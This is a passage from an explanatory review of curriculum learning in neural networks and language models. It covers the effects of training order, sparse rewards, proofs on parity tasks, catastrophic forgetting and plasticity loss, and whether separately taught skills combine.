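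Even the original order did not run from easy to hard as a schoolteacher would judge it. Low-scoring text included computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary, while some of the highest-scoring text was keyword lists. The scores did correlate with how hard the models found the text to predict, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.76. Code, for example, can be easy for a language model to predict because it is repetitive.

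Sorting also changed when the model read each source. In the word-frequency order, much of the material from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Exchange came early, medical abstracts came near the middle, and general web pages came late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't tell whether the model benefited from a gradual rise in difficulty or from reading code before web pages. To separate the two, someone could sort by difficulty within each source and keep the mixture of sources constant throughout.

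### Order in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so researchers can try more orders. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted by several measures of difficulty. Neither easy-first nor hard-first training worked best in every case. When the problems were sorted by number of reasoning steps, a Llama model scored 70.9 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems after hard-first training, 62.5 per cent after shuffled training and 60.4 per cent after easy-first training. On a harder set, a Gemma model did best after easy-first training, scoring 25.8 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent after hard-first training.

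Each of these test sets had 512 problems. At that size, scores around 60 or 70 per cent can differ by up to about six percentage points just because of which problems were chosen. The Llama model's gain of 8.4 points is larger than that, but many of the other reported differences are not. The paper also compares many combinations of model, measure and test, so some would show large differences by chance.

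Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, tested how often the effects of training order hold up when an experiment is repeated. In 761 fine-tuning runs, they taught models subjects such as algebra, calculus and geometry, and compared both orders for each pair of subjects. The biggest effect of order was 0.062 on a combined accuracy scale, large enough to pass their usual test, but repeating the whole comparison twice gave 0.010 and then −0.015. When they reran the experiment across six pairs of subjects, the same order did better again in only four.

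Chen and colleagues also found two ways in which a study of order can mislead. If one subject has more examples than another, reversing the order also changes how long the model trains on the last subject. They originally had 962 algebra examples and 622 calculus examples, and when they made the numbers equal, the better order reversed. The result can also depend on when training stops, since the better order changed three times within a single run. But mixing the subjects reliably worked better than teaching them one after the other, mostly because models taught in sequence forgot the first subject.

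These subjects did not depend on one another the way running depends on walking. The results therefore don't show whether order matters more when one skill is a step towards another, including for tasks that a system can't learn without intermediate steps.

In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (July 2026) taught a coding model to write new designs for neural networks. They trained it in stages, starting with example designs that closely resembled one another and moving on to more varied ones. Each stage continued from the model produced by the last. For comparison, they also ran five of the stages in one random order. They scored each batch of 15 designs by multiplying the share that worked by the accuracy of the best one.

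The random order's best score was about as good as the curriculum's, or better, at four of the five stages. Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that the curriculum's advantage was reliability. One batch in the random run contained no working designs, which never happened with the curriculum, and the average score at that stage was 0.142, compared with the curriculum's 0.215. But the random order had the higher average at two other stages, and the failed batch is weak evidence. If about 15 per cent of designs work, as the average score roughly implies, a batch of 15 will contain no working designs about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison used only one random order and one run, so the difference in reliability may not replicate.

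### Speed, accuracy and stability

All these studies measured how quickly a system learned, how accurate it became, or how stable its training was. Stability meant less noisy weight changes, or results that varied less from one batch of output to the next. A developer would value both kinds of stability, but neither is the predictability that GoodAI hoped for.

Jia and colleagues came closest to testing predictability, by measuring models' confidence. They found that models trained on easy problems first were more cautious, while those trained on hard problems first were more confident. A model's confidence could help users if it matched how often the model was right. For example, if about 80 of the 100 answers it gave with 80 per cent confidence were correct, people would know how far to trust it. A general drop in confidence doesn't ensure this match, because a model can be too cautious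 as well as too sure.

The order of training examples can change which questions a model gets right even when it has little effect on the overall score. In Elgaar and Amiri's smaller models, the verb order improved accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points, and the word-frequency order reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 points. None of the studies tested whether someone who knew the order could have predicted these differences.

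Testing whether a planned order makes a model more predictable would be fairly simple. Researchers could train several models on the same lessons, some in a planned order and some in shuffled order, and give forecasters the lesson plan for each. The forecasters would predict how each model would respond to new tasks, including which method it would use. If their forecasts were consistently better for the models trained in a planned order, this would be direct evidence that a planned order makes a system more predictable, even if all the models were equally accurate.

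## When must easy tasks come before hard ones?

In most of the ordering experiments, a network could learn something from every example, wherever it came in the sequence. Easy tasks matter far more when a beginner can learn nothing from the hard task. This often happens in RL, as with the child who has to get to the airport. It can also happen when a system learns from examples with correct answers, if getting closer to the right rule doesn't improve its predictions.

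### When rewards are too rare

A robot might have to unlock a door, open it, pick up a parcel, carry it inside and put it on a shelf. If it is rewarded only once the parcel is on the shelf, its reward is sparse, meaning that it rarely receives one. If it gets each step right one time in ten, it completes all five about once in 10⁵ = 100,000 tries. A teacher could instead reward it for unlocking the door until it can do so every time, then for opening the door, and so on. The robot would then need about ten tries to first succeed at each step, or about fifty for all five, plus the practice needed to master each one.

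Mastering each step matters because errors multiply. In a five-step task, a robot that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes the whole task 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and one that is 50 per cent reliable completes it only 3 per cent of the time. But a beginner with 50 per cent reliability still earns the full reward about once in 32 tries, so it can probably learn the task without separate lessons. With 20 steps, it would succeed about once in a million tries and would need those lessons.

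*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) tested this kind of effect by rearranging the six segments of the game's first level. Agents trained on the original layout, which introduces obstacles gradually, reached an average win rate of 94.7 per cent after 10,000 games. With the segments reversed, the average was 48.5 per cent, and four of the ten runs ended with a win rate below 10 per cent. With the segments in random orders, the average was 89.0 per cent, only about six percentage points below the original, and just one run in 50 ended below 10 per cent. Each layout is a different level, so some may simply be harder to play.

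The choice of practice tasks can matter more than their order. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a planned sequence of six practice environments with 30 random sequences of the same length. Agents trained on the planned sequence reached a 100 per cent success rate, while those trained on random sequences averaged 63 per cent, even when allowed to train for longer. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised their success rate only slightly, so most of the planned sequence's advantage seems to have come from its choice of environments.

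### Two early demonstrations

In *Flexible Shaping*, Krueger and Dayan (2009) taught a neural network a memory task in small steps. The network read a stream of digits and letters. If the most recent digit was 1, it had to respond to an X that came straight after an A, and if the digit was 2, to a Y that came straight after a B. So it had to remember the digit for a long time and the previous letter for a short time. Networks trained first on parts of the task learned the full task faster than networks trained on it from the start, and the advantage grew when the task required longer memory. The networks trained in steps also did better when some of the rules were later reversed.

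Krueger and Dayan's lessons saved time, but in *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) described a task that networks failed to learn at all without help. Each image contained three shapes, each made of five squares, at various sizes and angles, and the network had to decide whether all three were the same shape. Every standard method they tried did no better than guessing. They then trained the first part of a network to identify the shape at each location, and the second part to use that information to decide whether the shapes matched. This network learned the task almost perfectly.

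To teach the network about shapes, someone had to label the shape at each location, and the other methods didn't use those labels. Gülçehre and Bengio had also divided the network to match the two steps of the task. The experiment shows that teaching an intermediate skill can help a network learn a task it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of extra teaching.

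### Parity: a proof that order can matter

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) did separate the two, using a task called parity. The task is like a panel with 100 switches and a light. Five of the switches control the light, which is on when an even number of those five are down. The other 95 do nothing. A learner sees many settings of the switches, each with the resulting state of the light, and has to learn to predict the light. If "up" counts as +1 and "down" as −1, the product of the five relevant values is +1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off.

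There are about 75 million ways to choose five switches from 100. If each switch is up or down at random, a learner that has found four of the five relevant switches still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the fifth reverses the answer half the time. A neural network learns by small improvements, but here a nearly correct guess has the same error as a completely wrong one, so the network, like the robot, gets no credit for partial success. Other methods, such as solving a system of equations, can find the switches efficiently, so the difficulty comes from this way of learning rather than from the rule.

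*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) showed how easier examples help. Suppose each switch is down 1 per cent of the time, so a typical panel has about one switch down. If exactly one switch is down and the light is off, that switch must be one of the five.

The same effect appears in the statistics. Let μ be the average value of a switch and k the number of relevant switches. The covariance between a relevant switch and the light, or how much they vary together, is μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹. For an irrelevant switch it is zero. When switches are up or down at random, μ is 0, so the covariance is zero for relevant switches too and the two kinds look the same. When switches are down 1 per cent of the time, μ is 0.98, and with five relevant switches the covariance is 0.98⁴ − 0.98⁶, or about 0.037. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, which is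 easy to detect, so the network can identify the relevant switches one at a time.

Cornacchia and Mossel found that networks trained only on easy panels made errors on ordinary ones, because the training data included almost no panels with half their switches down. Their curriculum therefore starts with easy panels, which reveal the relevant switches, and then moves on to random ones, which teach the full rule.

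Cornacchia and Mossel let the teacher generate any examples, whereas Abbe and colleagues gave two learners the same collection, in which a small share of the panels were easy. One learner drew from the whole collection throughout, while the other followed a curriculum, training on the easy panels first and then on everything. For a panel with d switches and a fixed number of relevant ones, they proved that a small network with the curriculum can learn the rule in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. If fewer than about one panel in d⁴ is easy and at least six switches are relevant, a network of similar size without the curriculum needs at least about d² steps. Doubling the number of switches therefore roughly doubles the training time with the curriculum and at least quadruples it without. Without the curriculum, the easy panels are too rare to have much effect on any one training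 step.

The theorem shows that training without the curriculum takes longer, but not that it always fails. It also depends on simplifications, such as adding random noise to each training step, and the proof for the curriculum assumes that the network's two layers are trained one after the other. Abbe and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ordinary training, using 100 switches, five of them relevant. As easy panels became rarer, training took more steps without the curriculum but the same number with it. The curriculum did harm when half the panels were easy. With a million examples, networks could learn the rule even from entirely random panels, so easy panels were useful but not essential at this size.

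The curriculum also helped less with more complicated rules. When the answer combined one parity of five switches with another of six different switches, starting with easy panels helped the network learn only the first. Cornacchia and Mossel proved a more general limit. They studied rules that depend on one set of switches when few are up and on a completely different set when many are, so early lessons can teach a network about the first set without teaching it anything about the second. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a rule of this kind that a network of reasonable size can't learn in a reasonable number of steps. Easy cases prepare a learner for hard ones only if the two have enough in common, and a teacher who doesn't yet understand the hard cases may not know whether they do.

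### Theorems about reasoning models

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) points out that earlier proofs relied on specially designed data, unusual networks or unusual training methods. Newer work starts from a pretrained language model that can already solve some problems.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses what to practise from a large collection of problems. The paper assumes a program that checks final answers perfectly, and a family of possible models that includes one that is always right. The method trains a model, finds the problems that model gets wrong, and trains another model with more weight on those problems. After several rounds, the models vote on each answer.

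Ordinary fine-tuning needs about d/ε worked solutions, where d is the complexity of the family of models and ε is the share of problems the finished system may get wrong. The adaptive method needs only about d, apart from factors that grow slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would therefore take ten times as many worked solutions with ordinary fine-tuning, but only slightly more with the adaptive method. The system still needs about d/ε problems to choose from.

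In RL, the model generates its own solutions, and training effort depends mainly on the number of attempts. If the starting model finds correct reasoning once in C attempts, the adaptive method reduces the total number of attempts from about dC/ε to about dC + d/ε. With d = 1,000, C = 1,000 and an error rate ε of 1 per cent, the total falls from 100 million to 1.1 million, ignoring the slowly growing factors.

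This method focuses on the problems the system currently fails, rather than moving from easy to hard, and drops any that the starting model has almost no chance of solving. It therefore makes training more efficient but doesn't bring much harder problems within reach. It also reduces the number of worked solutions needed only if the goal is a correct final answer. If the system must reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well, it again needs about d/ε worked solutions, because the checker can't verify the intermediate steps. This is a serious limitation for people who want to predict how a system will solve a problem.

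*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that are too hard for the system at first. The problems are calculations that apply the same rule at every step, such as keeping a running total on a 12-hour clock, so any stretch of a long calculation is a shorter problem of the same kind. The system cuts long problems into short ones, learns to solve those and chains the results. Errors build up, so it must solve each short problem very reliably. To guarantee that a chain of 100 short problems is right at least three-quarters of the time, the system must get each one wrong at most once in 400 times on average. It reaches this accuracy by training further models on the short problems that earlier models got wrong.

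Rajaraman and colleagues proved large savings in two settings. In one, the system can ask a teacher for the correct state at any step it chooses. Standard methods need a number of answers proportional to the calculation's length, T. With the new method, the number grows roughly like 2^√(log₂ T). For a calculation of 65,536 steps, this expression equals 16, although the real number of answers is larger because the formula leaves out other factors.

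In the other setting, RL, the starting model needs a reasonable chance of success only on short blocks. Suppose it gets a block of ten steps right half the time. A calculation of 200 steps has 20 blocks, so the model gets them all right about once in a million tries. If a checker confirms the result of each block before the model continues, each block takes about two tries, or about 40 in all. This is how the robot learned to deliver the parcel, except that the system now divides up the task itself. It then trains on the blocks so it can eventually do the whole calculation without the checker.

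The proofs require a checker that can judge the result at the end of every block, a rule that involves no chance, and a model whose output depends only on the current state. Most language models can also use earlier text, both what they were given and what they generated. Arithmetic fits the assumptions fairly well, but writing a legal argument does not, because nobody has a program that can reliably check whether the first third of one is correct.

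### Keeping problems at the right difficulty

Many RL methods for language models have the model attempt each problem several times and learn from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If the model succeeds half the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures more than 99 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, all eight will fail about 92 per cent of the time, leaving no difference to learn from. The same happens when a problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds.

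Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, describe AdaRFT, a method that keeps a model near the middle of this range. They first had another model attempt each mathematics problem 128 times, and used its failure rate as a difficulty score from 0 to 100. AdaRFT then repeats four steps:

1. It selects the problems whose scores are closest to a target difficulty, T.
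2. The model attempts them, and AdaRFT records the share it gets right, R.
3. The RL algorithm updates the model.
4. AdaRFT changes the target to T + η × tanh(α(R − β)), within the range of available scores.

Here β is the desired success rate, normally 0.5, and η and α control how strongly the target responds. The tanh function limits the size of each change. For example, with η = 50 and α = 2, a success rate of 80 per cent would raise the target by about 27 points, and one of 20 per cent would lower it by the same amount.

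AdaRFT cut training time by up to half, and the final models were usually at least as accurate as those trained without it. The gains were largest when the training problems were mostly easy or mostly hard. The results show that adjusting the difficulty makes training more efficient, but not that the models needed this to learn the harder problems.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 programs that each generate unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. Training on each kind starts at the lowest level of difficulty. In sorting, a higher level means a longer list. When the model solves at least 90 per cent of the problems at its current highest level, the program adds the next level, and it eventually drops the easiest levels. The model moves up separately in each kind of problem, so it can be advanced in sorting and still a beginner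 at Sudoku.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already gone through extensive RL. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. But this comparison changed the problems as well as the way of adjusting their difficulty. In a fairer test, they trained models on the same kind of problem with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. Models trained with fixed difficulty either stopped improving early or learned slowly, while adaptive difficulty gave better results, including on 50 kinds of problem the models had not trained on.

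Evidence about order alone is weaker. *CURE-Med* (2026) describes RL for medical reasoning that starts with languages with plenty of training material and moves to those with little. Reversing this order lowered accuracy at all three model sizes tested. But the experiment compared the order only with its reverse, and the Mario results show that this difference can be much larger than the gain over a random order.

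Order may hardly matter if a model can already do part of the hard task. In the fine-tuning experiment by Vijayakumar and colleagues, training on the stages in a random order led to similar best scores, even though that order happened to begin with one of the curriculum's most advanced stages. The model was learning from worked examples, so it didn't have to succeed by chance before it could start learning.

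### What the teacher controls

When a system can learn a skill only by learning easier ones first, its teacher has some control over whether it learns the skill at all. Without separate lessons, the robot with a one-in-ten chance at each step has a 99 per cent chance of never delivering a parcel in 1,000 tries. A developer who didn't want it to learn to make deliveries could leave out the lessons and be fairly confident that it wouldn't learn.

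This control weakens as the starting system becomes more capable. A robot that gets each step right half the time will almost certainly deliver a parcel within 1,000 tries, whatever lessons it has missed. A pretrained language model may already have the intermediate skills, so a developer would have to test for them before assuming it lacks them. A system that can divide up problems itself, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' second paper, could also supply some of the missing lessons.

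Even complete control over which skills a system learns would not determine how it uses them. A robot that learned to unlock a door to deliver parcels can unlock it for other reasons.

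## Do systems keep earlier skills and reuse them?

A curriculum of small skills works only if the system retains the skills and keeps using them. If a robot forgets how to unlock a door while it learns to put parcels on a shelf, it can no longer make deliveries.

### The General AI Challenge

GoodAI designed its 2017 contest, the General AI Challenge, to test whether agents keep earlier skills and reuse them. Feyereisl and colleagues set two conditions on the number of steps an agent needs to solve a task. Let ϱ(α, T) be that number for agent α and task T. Let α₁₂ be the agent after learning tasks T₁ and T₂, and α₁₂₃ the same agent after also learning T₃.

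- Gradual learning requires ϱ(α₁₂, T₃) < ϱ(α, T₃). Having learned the first two tasks, the agent must solve the third in fewer steps than it would have needed without them.
- Avoiding catastrophic forgetting requires ϱ(α₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c × ϱ(α₁₂, T₂), where c is a constant for that agent. Learning the third task must not make the second much slower to solve again. If c is 2 and the agent could previously return to the second task and solve it in 50 steps, it may now take up to 100.

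Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could meet the gradual-learning condition without learning gradually. It might be faster only because it has got used to the format, and a step count doesn't show which earlier skill it used, if any. The forgetting condition also lets an agent lose a skill completely, as long as it relearns the skill quickly. That may be acceptable in a contest about efficiency, but a robot that forgets how to stop for people is dangerous until it relearns.

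At each step, the environment sent the agent a byte (roughly one typed character) and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sent a byte back. The agent got no signal showing which task it was doing or when a new one began. It moved to the next task after solving several examples in a row quickly enough, and it couldn't request an earlier task again.

The more advanced "mini-tasks" involved simple grammars. In some, the agent had to decide whether a string of characters belonged to a particular language. GoodAI split the mini-tasks into the skills they required and wrote a "micro-task" for each skill. In one of the simplest micro-tasks, the agent had to discover which of ten characters to send. A programmer, Frank Buss, commented on the launch post by Rosa (2017), *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, that he had failed this task by hand and understood it only after reading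 the code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some human testers hadn't got through the initial tasks either, though every task had been solved by someone.

GoodAI kept the evaluation curriculum secret so that contestants couldn't program in the answers. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the team modified and extended the public tasks and added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions, which made the tests much harder. GoodAI tested the agents with and without the scrambler.

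More than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the Gradual Learning round of the General AI Challenge, and GoodAI received 13 submissions, including eight working agents (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*). No agent finished the curriculum, and the best completed nearly 25 per cent of the tasks. The judges chose no winner, but four finalists shared $7,000 for their ideas.

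The contest results are weak evidence against gradual learning. The contest lasted six months, and one finalist had spent only about 150 hours of spare time on an entry. GoodAI also concluded that the byte format had caused unnecessary technical problems and that some early tasks had switched examples too soon. Some submissions used the full 24 hours allowed on the first task and never acquired a skill, so their results can't show whether systems reuse or forget what they learn.

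### Why neural networks forget

A neural network forgets old skills because its skills share weights, and training on a new skill changes those weights to reduce errors on the new skill alone. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and responds to an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Skill A is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the network has learned it with both weights equal to 1. Skill B is to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training on B raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ doesn't affect the answer to B's input. The network now answers 4 to A's input instead of 2.

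The network could represent both skills, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer each time. But nothing in the examples of B caused training to change w₂.

Rehearsal fixes this by mixing old examples with the new ones. If the tiny network trains on A and B alternately, its weights settle at 3 and −1. But teachers have to keep the old examples and spend time training on them again. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that old data is often unavailable for efficiency or privacy reasons.

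Mixing a few old examples into the fine-tuning data may not be enough to preserve earlier skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples are old, the mixture that best fits the data has only a 5 per cent share of old behaviour. Real models can often use the prompt to select the right behaviour, so they may keep more of the old one.

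Another remedy protects the weights that matter most to old skills. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty of this form to the training error:

½ Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θ̃ₖ is the value of weight k after the old task, θₖ is its current value, and Fₖ measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. Changing an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty. In the tiny network, both weights matter equally to A. If the penalty counts as much as the error on B, w₁ stops halfway, at 2. The network then outputs 3 for A and 2 for B, so it has half-forgotten A and half-learned B. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses the solution in which both weights change and their effects on A cancel out. Luo and colleagues add that estimating each weight's importance takes extra computation and memory, which makes the method hard to use on large models.

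Progressive networks, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2016, avoid overwriting altogether. They freeze the network that learned the old task and add a new column of units for the next one. Connections between columns let the new column use what the frozen ones compute. The old skill can't change, but the network grows with every task. If each column connects to all the earlier ones, ten skills require 45 sets of connections between columns, and a thousand require 499,500. The system also needs a signal indicating which column to use, and GoodAI's contest wouldn't have provided one. Skills can also be stored outside the network, though that has its own drawbacks.

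### When a network stops learning

Protecting old skills doesn't guarantee that a network keeps its plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the networks learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder on average. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a much simpler linear network, or did worse.

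In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same objects, which suggests it was reusing what it had learned. This advantage disappeared after 40 kinds, and by 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the other network's. Forgetting wasn't the main cause, because the network kept training on the old kinds.

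Dohare and colleagues found similar losses in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant had to relearn how to walk whenever the friction of the floor changed, and it did worse after each change. When the friction stayed the same, its performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. Many of the network's units had become almost inactive, and its weights had grown.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to new random values at each step. It preserved plasticity in these experiments. In a system built from taught skills, though, it could damage skills that are rarely needed, such as an emergency stop, because the units that support them may rarely be active. Teachers would have to test for this.

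Language models also lose plasticity, though larger ones do so later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Larger models got better at this at first, so their earlier learning was helping, but all of them eventually got worse.

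They estimated that the decline begins after T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269 language lessons, where P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling P therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second figure is uncertain because that model is over 20 times larger than any they tested. Three small models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of the languages throughout, so teaching one language at a time can't be the only cause.

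### Forgetting in language models

How much a language model forgets depends partly on how people train it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, science or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, RL preserved earlier abilities much better.

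Their explanation is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would almost never have given. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give answer y. Suppose the original model, when asked for an even number, says "2" 80 per cent of the time and "4" otherwise. If fine-tuning raises the share of "2" to 90 per cent, the divergence is about 0.04. If it lowers that share to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 1.36. Both fine-tuned models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

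In a small image network, a curve based on the KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL-based curve explained 71 per cent. The two-weight example shows how a larger change in the weights can do less damage. Moving them from (1, 1) to (3, −1) is a larger change than moving them to (3, 1), but only the move to (3, 1) destroys skill A.

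Shenfeld and colleagues also gave the image network supervised training with correct answers chosen to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour, and it forgot even less than with RL. Training a model on answers close to what it already does might therefore protect its old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a practical way to approximate this. They had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, which greatly reduced forgetting. Using only answers generated before training began was not enough.

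New lessons can damage earlier skills even when the lessons are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier trained only on correct demonstrations. Fitting the style of the demonstrations can shift the boundary between categories, so the model gets earlier cases wrong.

Two studies from July 2026 qualify the favourable results for RL. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests used tasks that were too familiar or too similar. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five newer tasks that combine images and reasoning, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With GRPO, a widely used RL method, average accuracy fell from 59.3 per cent, when they tested each task straight after training on it, to 48.5 per cent across the same tasks at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell about twice as far, from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent.

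Luo and colleagues then protected the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks, which requires little extra computation. When they used this method with RL, the average score fell only from 69.7 per cent straight after each task to 67.3 per cent at the end. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model ended with higher scores in every area than it had at the start. They also tried self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information, such as feedback, corrects the model's own answers token by token. With this method, the mathematics score rose to 56 per cent but fell to 34 per cent after the other lessons, and the tool-use score, originally 49 per cent, ended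 at about 10 per cent. In one version, the model collapsed almost completely after the third subject. Training on a model's own answers is therefore not enough to protect its skills.

When Wang and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, self-distillation most harmed tasks that were moderately similar to the new one. Very similar and very different tasks usually improved. This could be a problem for a curriculum of small skills, because its lessons are related by design. A new lesson might strengthen the skill it builds on but damage another related one.

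Ordinary development seems to cause less forgetting than these experiments do. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to each question before and after training, across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses in cultural and general knowledge, and the patterns were similar for RL and supervised fine-tuning. Larger models generally forgot less. Among models given a lot of reasoning training, those trained on a broad mix tended to keep more than those trained narrowly on code. Teaching one small skill at a time is closer to the narrow case, unless developers keep mixing in earlier training material.

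### Testing skills again

A model that passes a test for a skill can get worse at that skill during any later stage of training, even if the skill matters for safety. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The further the models moved from their original behaviour, the lower they scored on both safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less.

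An average score can hide such losses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after a lesson, but afterwards misses ten it had got right and gets right ten it had missed. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many of the losses are lucky guesses that didn't recur. Here the estimate is (0.3/3) × 0.3 = 3 per cent, or three questions, so about seven of the ten losses are probably real forgetting.

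Repeating every earlier test after each lesson would take 500,500 tests for a curriculum of 1,000 skills, compared with 1,000 if each skill were tested once. Automatic checks make repeated testing easier for skills such as sorting a list, but not for those that need human judgement. Teachers could test the most important skills every time and sample the rest. If a lesson damaged 1 per cent of the skills, a random sample of 300 would include at least one damaged skill about 95 per cent of the time, though it wouldn't identify damaged skills outside the sample.

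Measuring how far behaviour has changed can sometimes replace a full test. Luo and colleagues proved that the average score on an old task can change by at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the change to 10 percentage points, but a divergence of 0.01 allows a change of 100 points, which is the full range of scores. Teachers also need examples of the old task to measure D.

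A model can fail a test of a skill it still has. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code answered ordinary questions with code, or put the answer inside code, so the test didn't detect knowledge they still had. This matters when developers want a model to lose a harmful skill, because the skill may only be harder to bring out. They could check by briefly retraining a copy of the model and counting how many steps it needs to recover the skill, much as GoodAI's forgetting condition does. If the copy recovers the skill much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, they shouldn't treat the skill as gone.

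## Do separately taught skills combine into larger ones?

An AI system can keep every skill it has learned and still fail at a task that needs several of them. A pupil who can measure a wall and add numbers may still be unable to work out how much skirting board a room needs. Researchers test whether skills combine by teaching them to a system one at a time and then setting tasks that need more than one.

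Editing a list is a simple example. An atomic task uses one skill once, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3]. Programmers count positions from zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task applies several operations in turn, each to the result of the one before. "Insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, then insert 5 at position 1" turns [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. A system that did the last insertion correctly, but on the original list, would get [1, 5, 2, 3].

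### Teaching a model to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't tell from the names what they did. They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to work out each function's output from its name and the input. They then trained copies of this model with RL on either single functions or nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), which applies func_2 to the output of func_16. In both cases, they rewarded only correct final answers. The tests used functions from fine-tuning that were not used in RL.

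RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but the model still solved fewer than 25 per cent of nested pairs and almost no problems with three or more functions. If it had only made occasional mistakes on individual functions, it should have solved about 81 per cent of the pairs (0.9²) and 73 per cent of the triples (0.9³). Yuan and colleagues found that in more than half of its mistakes on triples, it had ignored the nesting, for instance by considering only one function. In over a third, it had misunderstood how the functions fitted together.

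RL on nested pairs largely fixed this. The model then solved 64 per cent of new pairs, about 30 per cent of triples and 15 per cent of problems with four functions, although it had never practised more than two at a time. It no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs helped much less, and accuracy on triples never rose above 2.6 per cent. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly concluded that models learning from examples in their prompt have to recognise that a task is a composition and match each skill to the right step.

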